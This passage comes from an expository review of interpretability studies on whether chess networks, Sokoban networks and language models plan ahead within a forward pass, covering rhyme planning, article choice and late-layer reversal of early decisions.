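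A study of a newer Leela network suggests that it processes different lines of play largely in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only about 7% on average. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. This arrangement suits a forward pass, which performs many computations at once.

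### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what happens inside the same network when it gets a puzzle wrong. At each layer, they used a technique called the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This shows which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at that layer.

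The readings make sense as chess. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, then to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice. When the researchers had the layers play against one another, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to about 1,000 after the sixth. It was only 1,117 after the twelfth, then climbed to 1,670 after the next-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. Through most of the layers, the ranking of moves bore almost no relation to the final one, so the late layers substantially reorder the moves.

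The network's later layers sometimes replace a correct move with a wrong one. Using filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The network also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been played. In the forgotten puzzles, the network could therefore finish the combination but did not choose its first move.

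With 15 layers to read from, an intermediate layer could pick the right move by luck. To check for this, the researchers repeated the earlier lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

| Test | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the follow-up's landing square | Unusually large effect in middle to late layers | Same pattern, somewhat smaller effect |
| Cutting the single link in L12H12 | Log odds fall by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles | Log odds fall by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles |
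| Best accuracy of a probe for the follow-up | 90% | 79% |

These tests use the probability that the correct move still has in the final output. In one forgotten checkmate, cutting the link reduced that probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so lookahead was still supporting the correct move even though the network gave another move a higher probability.

The tests show that lookahead was generally active in these positions, but not that it produced every intermediate solution. A narrower test used forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the network still ranked the correct move first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the single link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the solution may have relied on other links or on simpler cues.

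In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, when only the feed-forward part remained. The feed-forward part can't collect new information from other squares, so in these cases the network must have reweighted information that was already there rather than detected a flaw in the winning move at the last moment.

Sandmann and colleagues think that the cause is a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and 45.6% of the lines end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead. To measure this preference, they used formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score concepts such as the safety of one's king. For each layer they calculated

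preference = Σ *p*(*m*) × [ *c*(after *m*) − *c*(before) ],

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, *c* is the score for the concept, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers placed increasing weight on safety.

They then steered the activations against this preference. The most effective change reduced the influence of the opponent's threats at the next-to-last layer, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions helped much less.

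This supports the explanation but does not prove that the network had suppressed a known solution in every recovered puzzle. In the ordinary set, the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a network that plays more boldly will find some new solutions as well as recover old ones. The researchers also don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

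Leela's training target would have favoured the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if these positions had come up. The policy network learns to match the choices of the search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. This is evidence against the explanation that training had taught Leela to choose the safer moves in these positions. The preference for safer moves probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad, and it carries over to rare positions where it does harm. The last layer is useful overall, since it adds about 600 rating points.

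Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers removed a feature that detected one of White's pawns near the king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the original choice to too much weight on defence, but this is a single position that they chose to study in detail.

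In a forgotten puzzle, the network contains and uses information about a future move, but that information does not determine which move it chooses. We therefore can't predict a network's move from evidence of lookahead alone, or conclude from a wrong move that the network failed to look ahead.

### Planning with repeated computation

Leela has no further layers in which to revise its choice, but networks that play Sokoban can keep working on a plan. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are recurrent, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly and keep their activations from one step to the next. The standard version runs three layers three times before each action.

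Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read where such a network would push each box. The probes showed it forming a route, dropping it when it turned out to be blocked, and building a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the plan became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. To test whether the plan controlled the network's behaviour, they changed the activations to favour a longer route for a box. At the last layer, this worked in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random changes of similar size.

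Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time to improve its plan before making an irreversible push. But the researchers found little evidence that it held several plans at once and chose among them.

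*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later identified part of such a mechanism, tracing how the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route replace it. The researchers call this a form of backtracking. If two routes are equally good, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

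This kind of revision is easier for a network that repeats the same operation, because it can use that operation to extend a route, erase it and extend another. Looped transformers resemble the Sokoban networks in this respect more than standard transformers do.

### Why the results don't transfer directly to language models

Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Leela's training favored looking ahead to an unusual degree, because the network learned from the output of a search program that had already explored the consequences of each move. A language model is first trained to predict the next token of existing text, much of which takes little planning to predict.

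The architectures also differ. Every possible future move in chess has a landing square already on the board, so Leela has an obvious place to store information about it. A language model has no position for a word it has not yet written, so it would have to keep any plan for that word at the positions of earlier tokens, mixed with everything else it stores there. Researchers also lack an equivalent of the chess rules for determining which future words are possible, or of a chess engine for finding the best one.

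The override may not transfer to language models either. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which late layers of language models replaced correct answers because of false examples or a tendency to agree with the user, but a language model might also commit irrevocably to a choice well before its last layer. The chess network shows that a transformer can learn to use future events within one forward pass, but whether language models do so when they write has to be tested on language models.

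## Planned words inside language models

Before researchers had clear evidence that language models plan, they could use probes on a model's activations to predict, with some success, words it would write several tokens later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why the activations contained this information.

### Preparing for later tokens

A model might compute something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Alternatively, the model might compute only what helps predict the next token, and some of that might happen to be useful later. They call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. For example, a model might represent that a news story is about a trial because this helps it predict "court", then use the same information a sentence later to predict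 "judge".

Ordinary training could produce either. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation at that position, and also the computation at any earlier positions that it drew on through attention. If ℓⱼ is the error at position *j*, and θᵢ stands for the model's weights as used at position *i*, the adjustment depends on the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ.

Some terms in the training gradient improve each position's own prediction, while others make earlier positions more useful to later ones. Wu and colleagues removed the second kind, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read the activations at earlier positions, but training never rewards it for storing information there for later use. The performance gap between an ordinary model and a myopic one therefore measures how much this storage, called pre-caching, contributes.

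The first experiment tested whether transformers can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, each position received a random number *x* and a switch that determined whether the right answer was *x* or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network has little room to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. The ordinary models learned to do this. After the first layer, a probe could read sin(10*x*) for the current number, which only later positions needed. The ordinary models' error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the right answer was the sum. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answered zero would score 1.26.

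On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) only slightly. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier activations therefore came from breadcrumbs. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew.

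This method doesn't reveal what a model has prepared. A pre-cached result might be useful for many continuations without being a plan to write any particular word. To find plans for particular words, researchers turned to text in which a later word constrains the earlier ones. The second line of a rhyming couplet must end in a rhyme, and the rest of the line must lead up to it. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last moment may have a sentence that no rhyming word can finish. Grammar creates the same problem on a smaller scale, since the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

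### The rabbit couplet

The best-known experiment is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan, expecting it to write word by word and consider the rhyme only at the end of the line.

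The researchers used a transcoder to look inside the model. The feed-forward part of a layer is hard to interpret because each of its units responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the feed-forward part's output from the same input, using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

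Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward parts with the transcoder, kept the attention patterns from the original run, and traced which features had raised the probability of "rabbit". The resulting map describes the substitute network, which only approximates Haiku, so they tested the map by changing features in Haiku itself.

The map showed that at the newline, the token that ends the first line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The model had not yet written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but did not rhyme.

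They also tried the "green" intervention at each of the other tokens in turn, and it worked only at the newline. One would expect this if the model stores its choice of ending there and reads it back later.

These results could still mean that the model stored an ending but didn't use it until the last word. The researchers therefore traced what led the model to write "like", three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose different words that led to "habit".

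Finally, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, usually after changing the rest of the line to fit. For instance, a first line about moonlight led to a second line about a green meadow. In one line, the "rabbit" feature produced "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

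The 70% figure measures how well an added feature can control a line, not how often the model plans one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present the successes. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can plan the end of a line, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and later work has used open models.

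### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen based a test with two conditions on their strict definition of looking ahead. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word. In Haiku, the "green" result meets the first condition and the change to "like" meets the second.

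They applied the test to Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the first task, the models had to complete 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", with "a" or "an" and the right noun. In an online discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the Claude researchers explained that ordinary training rewards planning here because a model that will answer "An astronomer" can predict "An" well only if it has already worked out "astronomer".

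All the Qwen models got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but "a" is the commoner article, so a model can do well by always choosing it. The nouns that need "an" are the real test:

| Qwen-3 model | How often it chose "an" when needed | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Never | Rarely active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model was wrong than when it was right |
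| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active whether it was right or wrong |

To test whether the models used these features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero where a model had correctly chosen "an", and its performance fell. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", they raised the features to five times their usual strength, and the model chose "an" much more often. Raising random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", presumably because a model needs no plan to choose the default.

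Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. They changed the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an" specifically.

Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single word. This is less plausible for the second task, where a model must continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" because the answer is one. Smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog", while larger ones chose the right verb and had features for the number before they wrote it. The larger models therefore met both conditions, although they planned only a word or so ahead.

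### Couplets in Qwen-3

Rhyming requires looking further ahead, and the results for it were much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. But when they traced how the larger models arrived at their rhymes, the models had usually begun the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line. This brought the sound of the rhyme forward, and the model finished with a word that matched it.

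To test the first condition, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fair success rate for models that often fail to rhyme anyway, so the early representation causes the later rhyme.

For the second condition, the researchers compared two versions of the second line, each with its last word removed. The model had written one version normally and the other while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If steering had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, the model should finish the steered version with that rhyme more often. The researchers had the model complete both versions, still steering it towards the new rhyme, and it produced that rhyme about equally often in each. Steering had changed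 the words in the middle of the line, but those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

The researchers did find some planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features while models wrote simple stories, the models sometimes produced the whole phrase, and larger models did so more often. Few outputs were coherent and contained both the word and earlier words adapted to fit it.

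### Rhyme information that most models do not use

Haiku appears to store its planned ending at the newline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 open models do the same. The models came from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and had up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word that ends the second line, using activations at different tokens.

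The probes predicted the rhyme well at the newline. In the largest model of each family, they were clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma models, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The rhyming word comes eight tokens after the newline on average. On ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models hold information about the rhyme that they do not hold about ordinary words at that distance.

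The newline comes just after the word that sets the rhyme and can attend to it, so its activations might encode the sound of that word without any later computation using it. This evidence alone therefore does not establish that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the newline.

Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching. They paired first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model completed the first version, they replaced the activations at one token with those from the second version, and counted how often the completion rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results when they replaced the activations at every layer.

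| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word of line one | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In every other model, patching that token produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. A probe can read information about the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and the largest Llama model, but these models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. This is the clearest example so far of a language model containing information that has almost no effect on what it writes.

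Patching the newline leaves the original rhyme information intact at the last word. If a model used the information at both positions, the last word might override the altered newline. The test therefore shows that the information at the newline does not determine the rhyme in these models, but it can't quite exclude the possibility that this information contributes slightly.

Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B's rhyme depends on the last word of the first line in earlier layers and mainly on the newline in later ones. They call this shift a handoff. When they patched one layer at a time, changing the last word worked in the early layers but became much less effective around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to work, and at layer 33 it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time.

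Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry out most of the transfer. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. When the researchers changed only the information that these five heads carried from the last word to the newline, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

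The contrast between the models is large, but the patching experiments used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui don't know why Gemma-3-27B differs from the others. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the Llama model is more than twice as large.

### Do small models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more generous conclusion, that planning of this kind is universal and present even in models with 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using ten groups of rhyming words. To move a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they calculated

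steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

and added the result to the activations at a single token.

At the last word of the first line, the intervention worked in every model, and most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. At the newline, it had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B. So Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui broadly agree about where models keep the information. Ma and Rui also got the same pattern when they repeated their own experiment with steering vectors.

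They disagree about whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. I would expect that effect even in a model with no plan.

If the vector changes the sound that the first line seems to end in, a model that looks back only when it reaches the rhyme will match the new sound.

Maar and colleagues found better evidence in the words before the rhyme. They removed the last word of each second line and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. If the model had prepared for its rhyme, the remaining words should make that rhyme more likely. In every model, the word it added belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the steered rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. For example, Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, but when steered towards "-ight"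 it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" easy to guess.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which strongly favored the new rhyme whatever the intervening words were. This could have hidden a modest amount of preparation. The test without the first line is more sensitive, but a model can pass it by preparing only the last word or two. Some of the effect may also come from the poem's subject, since lines that rhyme with "night" are often about darkness and light.

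Both sets of results fit a model that adapts a few words near the end of a line. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced word choice only near that line's end.

The open models also seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to make the second line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, but could change the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Haiku's features, by contrast, represented particular words.

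Maar and colleagues' experiments with grammar agree better with those on Qwen-3. In all 23 models, steering from "heart" to "eye" at the end of a question also shifted the choice of article from "a" towards "an". This is compatible with the smallest Qwen models' failure to choose "an", because a representation can make the right article more likely without being strong enough to produce it. The prompts also differed, since Maar and colleagues showed each model an example answer with each article.

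In another test, the researchers asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys were left after four of seven were lost. Steering the model towards the answer "1" made it write "is" instead of "are" 93% of the time, and it then answered "1" in 58% of cases. When the researchers instead put "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed the planned number as well as the verb.

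### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used a stricter test on one small model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature counts as part of a plan only if it promotes a specific later token, and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

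Given the same line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the test. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model had apparently improvised the rhyme from the sound of the first line and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". One couplet does not refute an average effect across hundreds of lines, but it shows that a model can produce a good rhyme without a plan that this method can find.

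The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that it had solved. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the code for the second item contains a 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma, which allowed it to add an instruction on how to sort. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

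These classifications are less certain than the results for "an". Strong suppression can damage the output in ways unrelated to a plan, and the researchers had to exclude cases in which it produced nonsense. Some features also met the test even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted most strongly was related to the task.

Nainani and colleagues then tested the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for two continuations of a formula, a correct one containing "2" and an incorrect one containing a minus sign. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model produced the correct formula. The researchers conclude that the base model can already plan, and that instruction training helps it select the right target.

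### How far ahead the plans reach

The strongest evidence in open models concerns plans for the next word or two, as when a model writes "an" because it plans to write "accountant". Claude Haiku's plan covered a whole line of verse, and the plan in the sorting program reached eight tokens ahead. Gemma-3-27B stores its rhyme a similar distance ahead, but the patching experiment did not test whether the model chooses the words in between to lead up to it. All these distances are short compared with a paragraph or an argument, and the tasks make a later word unusually predictable.

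These results do not set limits on what current models can do, because every model tested is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning improved with size. They suggest that training a model on text it has written itself may encourage planning further, because the model then has to continue from its own badly chosen "a".

Planning a word is also simpler than searching through possible continuations. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline and could use either, but nothing in the experiment shows that it worked out a line for each and compared them. The mention of a carrot may have been enough to favour "rabbit". The base version of Gemma-2-2B also had two continuations available and followed the wrong one, and there is no sign that it evaluated the formula each would produce.

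In these cases, the model has a planned final word and finds words that lead to it. To show that it also compares possible final words by how their lines would turn out, researchers would have to make one line worse without changing the appeal of its final word, then see whether the model switched to the other.

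## Whether later layers can undo an early decision

A search must be able to drop a candidate as well as find one. Within a forward pass, this means later layers must be able to reverse a preference that earlier layers have built up. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, argues that small language models do not do this. The study appeared in April 2026, and a July revision corrected several of its claims.

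The study uses the term "prolepsis" for a pattern in which the model settles on an answer in a fairly early layer, particular attention heads carry that answer to the output, and no remaining layer reverses it, even if it is wrong. Commitment is the point in a forward pass after which no layer changes the decision. Every pass reaches this point by its last layer, so the claim is only interesting if commitment comes while there are still layers left that could have changed the answer.

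### The backtracking budget

To try a candidate, reject it and replace it, a pass needs layers for each step in turn. Suppose a candidate first appears at layer *a*, the network needs *r* more layers to find what is wrong with it, and a further *s* layers to bring in a replacement. A network with *L* layers can do this only if

*a* + *r* + *s* ≤ *L*.

Once a candidate appears, the pass has only the remaining layers, *L* − *a*, in which to revise it. Jacopin studied two small open models with the logit lens, the layer-by-layer readout that Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela. Rhyming words appeared with eleven layers to go in Gemma 2 2B and with about four to go in Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers. If finding a fault took three layers and replacing the word took three more, Gemma would have enough layers for one revision and Llama for none.

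Harder problems most need checking, but they leave fewer layers for it because their answers appear later. In the model that *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested on addition, the answer to a small sum appeared as early as layer 26 and usually ranked first by layer 34. The answer to a large sum appeared only around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply in the final layer, 44.

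The budget limits only candidates that a model tries one after another. A model can also hold several candidates at once in a single pass, as the chess network Leela seems to do with lines of play. Rejecting one then only requires giving it less weight. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Activations in early layers are not in the format that the output step expects, so the researchers trained a translation for each layer. Using these translations, they often found the model's eventual choice among the leading candidates from the first layer onwards.

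On average, that choice pulled ahead of the other candidates over the next three-fifths of the network. In deeper models, most of the extra layers were part of this middle stage, so extra depth seems to be used mainly for choosing among existing candidates. Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and a model can narrow its candidates gradually without reversing an earlier decision.

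### Replacing a rhyme

Jacopin's main experiment followed the design of Anthropic's work on Claude's rhymes. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth stops one word short. Jacopin used a transcoder to suppress Gemma's features for words like "out" and inject a feature for "around", repeating this at each token of the prompt in turn. The probability of "around" stayed at about 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

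The original version presented this as a replication of the finding that Claude stores its planned ending at the newline. The revised version corrects this, since the position that matters in these models is the final token of the prompt. Later experiments showed that the same intervention has no effect at the newline.

The correction weakens the case for a plan, because at the final token the model is about to write the word anyway. Jacopin chose each feature because its output closely resembled the model's representation of a particular word. Adding such a feature where the model picks its next word should make that word more likely whether or not the model plans. In a run with a larger transcoder, a feature for "black" raised that word's probability to 0.522 when injected in the last layer, where no later attention head could carry it to another position. Nainani and colleagues' results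 for the same model also suggest improvisation, since the features for the rhyme word "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it.

The jump to 0.457 was also unusual. Jacopin tested 136 pairs, combining four prompts with 34 alternative rhyme groups. In 95 of them (70%), the injected word's probability was highest when the injection came at the last token. But that probability reached 0.1 in only nine of the 136 pairs, and in 98 it stayed below one in a million. Most of the 95 pairs therefore showed very small effects.

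### The heads that carry the decision

To find out how the decision reaches the output, Jacopin measured how the intervention changed the attention from each of Gemma's 208 heads to the position where it was made. A head in layer 21 changed most, and its attention weight fell from 0.316 to 0.270. The weight rose from 0.107 to 0.134 for a head in layer 20, and from 0.493 to 0.508 for one in layer 17. Jacopin calls these routing heads and interprets the changes as some heads dropping the old rhyme while others pick up the new one.

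The measurements come from a single prompt for each transcoder and show only that the heads respond. Jacopin injected the "around" feature at layer 22, above all three heads, so the injection cannot have changed them within the same pass. The suppression of the old rhyme starts at layer 16, so it is a more likely cause. Consistent with this, the change in the layer-21 head was 13 times smaller when Jacopin injected the new feature without suppressing the old ones.

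To show that these heads carry the decision, researchers would have to disable them, or alter what they transmit, and check whether the rhyme changes. Ma and Rui did this for five heads in Gemma-3-27B. Jacopin's study does not include such a test.

### Skipping layers and replacing facts

Jacopin also had Gemma write the ends of ten couplets with some of its layers switched off:

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
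|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5 to 9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22 to 25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24 and 25 | 8 of 10 |

The absence of rhymes in ten attempts is weak evidence for the study's claim that layers 22 to 25 are necessary for commitment, because the complete model rhymed only twice in ten. A model that rhymes 20% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

The last row is harder to attribute to chance, and it counts against the claim. Without its last two layers, the model rhymed in eight couplets instead of two, so those layers seem to replace rhyming words with others. Jacopin describes these layers as refining the output, but they undo the rhyme. The result is only suggestive, because the test used ten couplets and skipping layers can disturb a model in other ways.

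The second task tested fact recall in Llama 3.2 1B, using 89 pairs of prompts. Jacopin replaced the activations at the tokens that name a fact's subject with those from a prompt about a different subject, in blocks of four layers. This changed 22.5% of predictions in the first four layers, 17.6% in layers 8 to 11, and none of 596 in layers 12 to 15. Of the changed predictions, 48.3% became the right answer for the other subject. Jacopin concludes that the model's decision is irrevocable by layer 12.

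A simpler explanation is that the model writes its answer at the last token, so attention has to bring information about the subject there. Once it has, changing the subject's activations no longer affects the answer, even if later layers could still change it at the last token. In the Gemma-3-27B handoff, for example, patching the newline could still change the rhyme after patching the last word had mostly stopped working.

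Intervening at the position where the model gives its answer is more informative. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. At that position, they pasted in activations from a different task, in which the possible answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later layer.

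The early layers' work at that position was therefore replaceable, because the later layers could still draw the necessary information from the rest of the prompt. *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, a self-published preprint, reports a similar threshold in three small models, including Gemma 2 2B. Swapping in activations from another run had almost no effect in early layers but flipped the output in layers starting 62–71% of the way through the network. These experiments support the idea of a commitment point better than the factual patching does, although a model that fails to recover from pasted activations might still revise a choice it made itself.

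### An attempt to reverse the choice

Jacopin also tried to overturn a decision directly. After inducing "around" in Gemma as before, Jacopin injected a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25 of the same pass, at up to twice the strength used for "around". The probability of "back" rose from less than one in a billion to only 14 in a million. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and the attention of the layer-21 head stayed the same.

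Jacopin reports no control run that injects the "back" feature in those three layers without "around" already in place. Most features in the main sweep did almost nothing, so this one may have been too weak to work even without "around". At least one feature from the same rhyme group passed 0.1 in the sweep, but that doesn't show that the "back" feature works at these layers. The layer-21 head's steady attention isn't evidence either way, because nothing added at layer 23 can affect layer 21 in the same pass.

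The test has a more basic problem, which a control would not fix. Jacopin, not Gemma, chose "around", and added it in layers 22 to 25, including the layers where "back" was supposed to displace it. The test shows which of two artificial pushes is stronger, but not what the model does when its own early choice turns out to be bad. Three layers may also be too few for any correction.

The revised version is also more cautious about depth. In Llama, rhyming words appear in the middle layers but are gone by the last one, while in Gemma they persist. Jacopin suggests that 16 layers are enough to search for a rhyme but not to commit to one, and now calls this a hypothesis. A comparison of two models cannot establish it, especially since they also differ in training data, vocabulary and attention design.

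The comparison also reveals a weakness in the definition. The study counts a rhyme that disappears in Llama's last layer as a failure to commit, and one that survives in Gemma as an irrevocable commitment. If a candidate that a late layer removes never qualifies as a commitment, no reversal could be evidence against the claim. A fair test would first identify committed decisions by some other sign, then check how many survive.

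Both tasks also resemble retrieval, as Jacopin acknowledges. The model recalls a rhyme or a fact and does not need to compare the consequences of different options. Whether the same pattern holds when a model has to weigh alternatives is unknown.

### Whether the residual stream protects a leading answer

Early answers might persist without dedicated heads to sustain them, because layers only add to the residual stream and a strong signal may tend to stay strong. Jacopin raises this possibility and cannot rule it out, but suggests that dedicated heads at least help maintain a decision, because rhymes and facts involve heads at different depths.

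The arithmetic of the residual stream does not prevent a reversal. Apart from a final rescaling that does not affect the ranking, the score of a token *t* is

score(*t*) = *w*ₜ · (*h*ₘ + Δₘ₊₁ + … + Δ_L),

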